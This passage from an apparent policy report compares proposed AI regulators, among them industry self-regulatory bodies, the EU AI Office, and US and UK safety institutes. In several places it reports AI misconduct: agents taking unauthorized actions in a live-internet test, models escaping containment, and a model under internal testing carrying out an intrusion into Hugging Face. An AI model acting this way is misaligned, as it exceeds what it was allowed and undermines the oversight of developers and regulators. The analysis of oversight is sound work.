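FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A broker must join FINRA to do business, and fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA can fine members, suspend them or ban them for life. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

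Thomas argues that industry-run regulation under government supervision suits AI because each developer fears losing customers if it spends longer on safety than its rivals do. A binding rule removes that fear, and a statute can protect competitors from antitrust suits when they agree on safety measures. An industry-funded body could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

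Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have made similar proposals. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. The reported Treasury plan is much less detailed. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, it was unclear how the body would be funded, what tests it would require or what the SEC would do.

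| Proposal | Board | Rules | Enforcement | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (July version) | Independent majority; developers elect the other members | Staff draft them and the supervising agency must approve them | Audits and tests before use; the agency handles suspensions and large fines | Companies with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations |
| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives | The body sets standards, subject to a government veto | Annual outside audits; developers vouch for compliance before release | Developers of frontier models |
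| Hassabis | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The body designs tests, at first in consultation with developers | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, compulsory later | Developers whose models reach set scores |
| Reported Treasury plan | Not public | AI companies and Wall Street would help set standards | Not public | Not public |

In April, Thomas proposed giving every developer a seat on the board and having developers pay the fees. By July he preferred elected industry seats, so that no single firm could push through rules that suited it. He also wanted the money to come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold it. The levy would reduce developers' influence less than it seems to, because Google both sells computing power and builds models.

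All three published proposals focus on whether a developer may release a model. Hassabis would test agents for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, and Thomas would also audit training, internal use and monitoring after release. Those checks could catch a dangerous model, but not the drug-ordering loop described earlier, because each of its four models could pass every test. Most of the firms whose agents interact would not be members, nor would a platform that only runs other companies' models.

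Google proposes to leave AI below the frontier to existing laws, with no new regulator. This would include an ordinary model that runs invoice agents at 1,000 firms. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Google names NERC as a precedent but does not adopt its wide membership. NERC's rules cover companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and electricity users vote on those rules. The reported Treasury plan comes closest to that breadth because it would give Wall Street, a large user of AI, a role in setting standards. A body for systemic risk would also need to include hospitals, energy companies and agent platforms.

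One useful idea Thomas borrows from NERC is a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers, who could take warnings straight to the board. If officers from the four developers in the Irregular case had met weekly, they could have compared notes and found the connection within days.

Under Google's audit rules, the FARO could miss such a connection. A company could respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality keeps trade secrets and unfixed flaws from becoming public, but the FARO would need the original findings, including those about faults already repaired, to see whether several companies had the same problem.

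### Industry capture and other objections

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. FINRA's predecessor, the industry body that policed dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, is a clear case. In 1994 two economists found that these dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The regulator had not stopped the practice, and the SEC later made it give the public more seats on its board. No single quote looked suspicious, so the pattern emerged only when outsiders studied data from many dealers. Supervisors of AI agents should therefore let independent researchers examine pooled records too.

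*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are too low to make large firms spend enough on compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not label a single brokerage high-risk in the first year it could do so, though SLCG believed that at least 13 qualified. SLCG sells advice to law firms in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding fault. Kahn also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepts starting with a voluntary system for practical reasons but wants a precise plan for making it compulsory.

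Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare developers that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. All three work at think tanks, and they doubt that a majority of independent board members is enough, because those members' interests can shift over time. They would split the work between separate institutions:

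- Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment.
- Public-interest organisations such as RAND would carry out the evaluations.

They also object that a body with early access to every advanced model would be a prime target for spies, and that allied governments may not accept an American industry body as an international judge. They add that a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards, so they would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. Such changes matter especially for agents, which can behave differently after their owners add a tool.

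To guard against capture, Thomas would require candidates for independent board seats to win majorities among both the industry members and the existing independents. This would keep out obvious industry allies, but it might also exclude the industry's toughest critics. He adds that the supervising agency could punish the body for failing to enforce its rules. Separating funding from evaluation would protect independence better, but his single body could act faster because it would not depend on three institutions cooperating.

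*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues for giving such bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The Cato Institute worries more about the government's influence over them. When Congress created supervised self-regulation for securities in the 1930s, it expected the SEC to intervene rarely. After the private bodies failed repeatedly, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the private bodies gradually came to work more like parts of the government. An AI body that could keep a product off the market would face the same pressure to work like part of the government, partly for constitutional reasons.

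Cato proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows its subject. For example, one for cyber risks could answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. The federal AI testing centre would set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists would probably write better tests, but a fault that stopped both payments and prescriptions might fall outside the remit of every body. Cato's plan would need another body to combine data from the others, so legislators would again face the problem of running a council.

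### Anthropic's case for a direct regulator

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on outside testing and a single national system, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). But Anthropic wants the government to regulate developers directly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft the company has shared with members of Congress. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review them and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger.

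Developers would have no vote on the rules under this design, which avoids a problem that Thomas has to manage with elections and vetoes. They would still have influence, since a developer wrote the first draft. The bill would also make intervention difficult. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

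In the pharmacy example, 100 people ended up in hospital when no one intervened, but the bill would give the department no power to stop the model because the cause was a faulty update. The department would also need a judge's approval, so it could not issue another order like its export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which needed no court approval. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model, so an agency that saw the harm first could not issue a faster order.

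### The White House Accord and California's SB 813

Demis Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' July report, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. By early December, neither Congress nor the White House appeared to have created one. On 29 September, the administration instead signed a voluntary accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

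The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out the accord's four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, and includes preventing models from hacking into systems unintentionally. It could therefore apply to internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act largely leave out such tests.

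Each company's internal team and outside auditor are due by 31 December 2026. By then, the companies must also announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA (2026). The minimum standards due a month later are internal, so two companies could meet the deadline with very different rules. The accord does not require their auditors to report to a public body.

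In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) thinks the accord is in many ways a positive step but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unresolved. One gap for systemic risk is that Amazon and Microsoft, which sell tools for running agents, did not sign. The accord resembles NERC before 2003, when companies met, agreed on good practice and faced no penalty for ignoring it, though the signatories accept that legislators may later turn the commitments into law. As an intermediate step, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary industry body protected from antitrust suits. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that met the body's approved standards.

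As Thomas described California's SB 813 in April 2026, when the bill was still pending, a state commission would set standards for private "independent verification organizations" and license them. AI companies that passed these organizations' checks would receive some protection from liability. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary and that the companies would have no direct role in writing standards. Excluding the companies from writing standards could also be an advantage, since it would make regulatory capture harder.

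Competition between verifiers could still weaken the checks if developers were free to choose the most lenient one. The liability protection also needs limits, because if a certified model failed at all 1,000 firms with invoice-paying agents, broad protection could leave those firms with the losses and give the developer less reason to prevent the next failure. California could instead make the protection depend on the developer promptly reporting faults to every customer, which would give firms not yet affected a chance to stop their agents in time.

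## The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Office can question developers of general-purpose AI models, test their models and restrict sales, which none of the financial councils described earlier can do. It belongs to the European Commission's digital policy department and has no legal identity of its own. The AI Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*). The Office's staff can investigate a developer, but the Commission is legally responsible for any resulting decision.

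The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It cannot give orders to developers. Until now, its chair has come from whichever country held the EU's rotating presidency. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board agreed in November to elect a chair to a two-year term instead.

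### Who sits on the scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the Office and national authorities and can formally warn the Office about a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. If there are suitable applicants, each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area gets one to three members. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries.

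Zenner (2025) says in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed the Commission for these quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert, and wanted people with experience of testing advanced models. The Commission appointed all 60 experts in June 2026. Eleven of the experts on its list, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the EEA, one fewer than the maximum.

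Panel members must not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The rules do much less to make them independent of the Commission, which appoints them, selects the chair after the panel recommends someone, and decides who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat. Members receive pay only for tasks that the Office requests, so they apparently receive none for preparing a warning on their own initiative.

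Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that panel member Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel's list still included him in November. He may help the two bodies understand each other, but the panel is supposed to alert the Office he now advises.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the Office. Article 90 of the Act and the implementing regulation set out the procedure:

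1. **Grounds.** The panel must suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Any panel member can start preparing an alert, but nobody outside the panel can issue one.
2. **Evidence.** To get a developer's documents, the panel must go through the Office. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, makes the request with the support of a third of the panel. The Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons for a refusal.
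3. **Vote.** More than half of all members must approve the alert, which means 31 when the panel is full.
4. **Content.** Article 90(3), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the developer's point of contact, the facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant.
5. **Decision.** Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the Office must either start using its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board before it acts.

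The Office can take longer than two weeks if it asks for more information, because the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The rule on closing an alert doesn't require the Office to give reasons, whereas authorities that receive a recommendation from the ESRB must explain why if they don't act on it. The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence, because the Commission's staff appoint the rapporteurs, who can request a developer's documents. Members preparing an alert on their own initiative may therefore have no rapporteur to do this.

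Other people can contact the Office directly. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels:

- an anonymous tool for whistleblowers with a professional link to a provider
- a complaints tool for anyone, which covers AI systems but not the duties of model developers
- a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect that its developer has broken the rules

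A hospital that only uses a purchasing agent could complain about the agent, but none of these channels would let it report a breach by the developer of the underlying model.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The table shows the Commission's main powers over model developers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | They must help it assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
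| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to its source code if needed | It must consult the Board, and either lack sufficient information or be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To order risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

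After a qualified alert about a concrete risk, the Commission can go straight to an evaluation. It can appoint panel members to carry it out. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

A developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though it can skip this step in an emergency. A company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that ignoring a request for information can lead to as large a fine as breaking the underlying rules.

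### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he may have seen the requests.

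Some of the requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises.

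As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, a formal evaluation under Article 92, or an order or fine against a model developer, though four months is a short time for a new regulator. The panel has so far helped the Office write its questions but has apparently not used its power to start a case.

Access to models has been slow. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report in The New Indian Express, says the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls. An unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, but if a US order forbade the developer to provide it, the company might be unable to obey both governments.

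The same report puts the Office's staff at about 125. In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers the Office far too small. The Office also promotes AI innovation, so not all of its staff work on enforcement.

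The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may also help settle a legal dispute. Benifei and three other members of Parliament argue that the current rules leave people unprotected while models are still in testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, which supports the Commission's reading, but it also contains the general exclusion for research and testing described earlier. No court has yet decided which provision prevails.

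### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems, the Act's term for products built on models. The original Act gave the Office powers over a system if the same company developed both the system and its model. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, made the Office the only supervisor of such systems from 2 August. It also extended the Office's sole supervision to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

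An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model therefore normally falls under the Office. If another company builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent, while the Office still supervises the model. An agent platform that runs only other companies' models would also usually fall under national authorities, unless it were part of a very large online platform.

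The Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU lets the Office enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose recurring penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. These powers cover only the AI systems under its supervision, so the Office cannot use them to investigate a developer that sells a model but builds no product on it. Agence Europe reports that during the negotiations, member states also exempted companies from answering a "simple request" about an AI system, though false answers can still lead to a fine.

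Several of the exceptions concern essential functions. National authorities keep responsibility for systems in regulated products such as medical devices, for high-risk systems that manage critical infrastructure, and for certain systems that financial institutions provide. These authorities know their industries better than the Office does, but dividing responsibility this way makes it harder for anyone to notice when one fault affects several industries.

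If a national authority suspects that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office can use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could prevent it from warning a banking supervisor about a threat to payments when no AI rule has been broken.

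### A cascade among three compliant models

Suppose the drug-ordering loop described earlier uses models from three developers. Hospitals' purchasing agents run on model A, and wholesalers' pricing agents run on model B. The delivery agents, which send scarce stock to the largest customers, run on model C. Patients at smaller hospitals go without the drug, although every developer has complied with the Act.

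A panel member who noticed the loop would have to report it under Article 90, which addresses the risk posed by a single general-purpose model. The panel could issue three alerts, one for each model, but each developer could reply that its model had worked normally and that the loop would continue if customers switched to another model.

Under Article 91, the Office could ask the developers how they assessed the risk. The EU's code of practice supports such questions, because it lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies a developer should consider. But the Office could not use Article 91 to get the most useful evidence, the record of orders and prices, because the hospitals and wholesalers hold it and the article applies only to model developers.

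Article 92 offers the best opportunity. Nothing in it appears to stop the Office from getting access to all three models and running them together in a simulated market, which no single developer could easily do. The Office would first have to treat the danger as a systemic risk of each model, and it is doubtful that the danger qualifies, because older models could produce the same loop.

Even if the simulation succeeded, the Commission would have poor remedies under Article 93. It could require the developer of model A to stop its model from rapidly increasing orders, but hospitals could switch to a model with no such limit. It could recall one of the models, but that would also take it away from thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the shortage. It could fine a developer for ignoring a Commission order, but not for the original shortage, because nobody had broken a rule.

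Article 82 comes closer to fitting the case because it covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. A national authority can order the company responsible to remove the risk. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that buys hospital supplies would probably not count as one. The main rules for high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

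Delay would make these problems worse. If orders grow by 20% a day, they will be about 13 times as large after the two weeks the Office has to process an alert. The Act would work better if one fault in model A caused all the failures, because the alert could then name the right model and its developer could fix the fault.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, find similar gaps in the rules for individual systems. They conclude that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. For example, its robustness rules focus more on technical backups than on failures that emerge only after long real-world interaction. Stronger rules for each agent might reduce such failures, but a regulator would still have to examine how the hospitals' and wholesalers' agents affect each other.

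### Systemic supervisor or product regulator

The Office can already put the same questions to every major developer, compare their answers and act on what it finds, all of which a systemic supervisor would need to do. The panel's expertise includes "emergent systemic risks", and in November the Act's separate forum for companies and civil society discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice. With enough staff, the Office could use information requests to look for weaknesses that several developers share, such as reliance on the same testing contractor.

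The Office's powers otherwise resemble those of a product regulator, because each applies to a particular model or system and the company responsible for it. It receives no regular reports showing which essential functions depend on which model, and it has no general power over firms that use agents. The scientific panel's initial work covers evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. None of these subjects specifically covers many firms' dependence on one model or interactions between different companies' agents.

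The Office regulates models and could supply much of the technical knowledge a systemic supervisor would need. Legislators could bring it closer to filling that role by allowing alerts about groups of models, giving it access to records from firms that use agents in essential functions, and letting it share warnings with sector regulators. The Commission could also begin running models from different developers together without a new law, at least where it already has grounds to evaluate each one.

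Because the Office is part of the Commission, a commissioner could also have reasons unrelated to the model for delaying a justified order. The Commission handles trade relations with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with those developers about the pace of AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

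Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office's "operational independence". Civil society groups and researchers have focused on enforcement instead. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

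The Google fine suggests that the Commission can act even under political pressure. Being part of the Commission also gives the Office powers that a separate agency might not get, because EU court rulings limit how much discretion legislators can give an agency. One safeguard would be to require the Office to publish its reasons whenever it closes a qualified alert, with a delay if they would reveal an unfixed flaw. The Commission would still make the final decision, but outsiders could judge whether the Office had answered the panel's evidence.

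## AI safety and security institutes as supervisors

Britain and the United States each set up and staffed an AI safety and security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, without giving it power over the companies that build the models. The EU, in contrast, gave its AI Office legal powers before the office had hired enough people to use them.

### Legal status, money and access

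The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it duties or powers, and the OECD's database of AI policies lists it among advisory bodies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it on 14 February 2025. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the research group AI Now Institute, described AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security.

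The American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Most proposals use its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

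NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign models. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That task would be awkward for a supervisor that needed a foreign regulator's help with a shared fault.

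Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million a year from a two-year $10 million loan to CAISI, which makes AISI's budget almost six times as large. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

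Both institutes depend on agreements that developers are free to refuse. Neither can require a developer to provide a model, fix it or delay its release. In 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

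South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than Britain's, which makes it harder to abolish, but it has little more leverage over large developers. It opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run it. But the Act lets the ministry, rather than the institute, demand documents, inspect companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

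The institutes compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST. It can help its members test in the same way, but it cannot make developers cooperate with those members.

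### A British test of agents on the live internet

In a July 2026 test, AISI ran AI agents 122 times with live internet access. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. That is about 8% of runs, but the sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

The 19 actions were also clustered. If they had occurred at random, they would have fallen in about 18 runs. An agent that had exceeded its instructions once seems to have been more likely to do so again, unless some tasks gave agents more opportunities. A monitor that stopped each agent after its first unsanctioned action would have prevented the other nine.

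AISI could publish this result and discuss it with developers, but it could not require anyone to install such a monitor, and no regulator had a duty to respond. The numbers also don't show whether agents at different firms would misbehave on the same day. To find out, AISI would need to test many agents together and know how real firms had connected theirs.

### The American order on access before release

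President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe a voluntary process:

1. Government agencies have 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities.
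2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A developer that declines to cooperate faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues expect that it might find it harder to win government contracts. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for Fable 5, so developers could reasonably doubt that cooperation would protect them.

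The order covers too little for a systemic supervisor. It selects models only by hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that ran the agents behind most card payments but was poor at hacking. The 30 days would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack either, because most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI was still testing. In the pharmacy example, an update to a service already in use introduced the fault. Holding every update for 30 days would catch more faults, but it would also delay the updates that fix them.

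### The case for giving institutes powers

The institutes already employ people who know how to test frontier models, whereas a new agency would have to hire such people. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI, which may have reported its findings privately.

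An institute can also see a model before anyone depends on it. The government suspended Fable three days after its release. If an institute had received the model a month earlier and had the power to hold it back, the dispute over its safeguards could have happened before any customer had built an agent on it.

Even good advice from an institute may have little effect if the institute has no power to enforce it. In October, CAISI and two security agencies recommended that developers confirm they have contained their agents before letting them resume work. The recommendation addresses the mistake OpenAI made when it resumed its tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, but a developer under pressure to finish a test can ignore the advice.

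### The case against

Companies may tell an enforcer less than they tell a scientific partner. In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report near-misses and other safety problems, but many pilots feared that the agency would use their reports against them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and removing the names. The scheme still operates. A developer could similarly give an enforcing institute everything the law required, but stop volunteering early versions of its models or the tests it was worried about.

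This objection applies more strongly to information that developers volunteer than to access itself. Nobody can count on a developer to volunteer a model that it expects to fail. The law could make access compulsory and let a separate body receive confidential reports.

An institute with the power to approve models would also have to judge its own work. If a model it approved later failed, it would have a motive to blame the customer rather than its test. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the science of testing is still unsettled, that benchmarks soon become too easy, and that results are often reported without their uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. Such a body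 could also check an institute's methods.

The last objection is that giving the institutes powers would make their scientific work political. CAISI's recent history supports the worry about politics, but it doesn't support withholding powers as the remedy. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. According to Transformer, in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super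 Intelligence Force*.

All this happened to an office that had no power to give developers orders. Enforcement powers would give politicians and companies more reason to interfere, but the law granting those powers could also give the director a fixed term and require the institute to publish its results. Some people see CAISI's link to the White House as an advantage because it might bring the center more attention and money.

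### How accident investigators stay separate

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise regulators freely. The Board can subpoena evidence, but it cannot write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. The Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations to the department within 90 days. Nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

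Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction but had not fully tested how they would cope with several alarms at once. The FAA had certified the aircraft, so if it had also been responsible for investigating the crashes, it would have been investigating its own decision.

The separation can also delay action on a sound recommendation for years. In July 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. That December, the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not finalise a rule requiring this until July 2008.

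An investigator for AI agents could not assume, as the NTSB usually can, that it would know when an accident had happened. An airliner crash is public within minutes, whereas the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only when that company disclosed it, three days after the intrusion ended. The investigator would therefore depend on a law requiring companies to report incidents. If it also tested models before release, it would face the same conflict of interest as an agency that both certifies aircraft and investigates crashes. Assigning testing, investigation and enforcement to three separate bodies would avoid that conflict, but they would compete for the same few experts.

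### Access, advice or conversion

Legislators could give an institute a legal right to test models and leave the supervisor or a court to act against developers that refuse access. The institute would only report what it found. The UK government came close to promising this in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. No such legislation has followed. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for a separate AI authority, but bills like his rarely become law without the government's support.

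Nguyen and colleagues would extend the institutes' access to models that developers have not released, and would combine it with several years of funding so that companies could not quietly withdraw either. They would publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings only to the developer, and classify information about dangerous capabilities. A supervisor for systemic risk would also need a way to warn a bank or hospital regulator about a flaw while it was still secret.

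The American proposals mostly strengthen CAISI without giving it a right to test models:

| Proposal | Change to CAISI | New power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill | Puts it into law | None; standards stay voluntary |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | Puts it into law, allows $20 million in funding, and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | None |
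| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in Commerce, and allows $100 million | It would license the auditors that frontier developers had to hire |
| Thomas's proposal | Splits it in two | One half would approve the industry's rules and could suspend models |

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the Senate bill, and Transformer describes the House bill and the draft. Under the draft, developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

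An institute could instead advise a supervisor, as the Office of Financial Research does for FSOC. AISI already works somewhat like this. It contributes to the work of British regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. CAISI helps the General Services Administration assess AI tools for federal agencies, according to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that CAISI has also begun work on security and identity standards for agents. Such standards could supply the common identifiers a supervisor would need to trace failures to a shared model.

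Advice is easy to ignore, though. CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before the suspension, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Legislators could require the supervisor to get the institute's written opinion before a long suspension, publish it once that was safe, and explain any disagreement. If an order had to take effect within minutes, the opinion could come afterwards.

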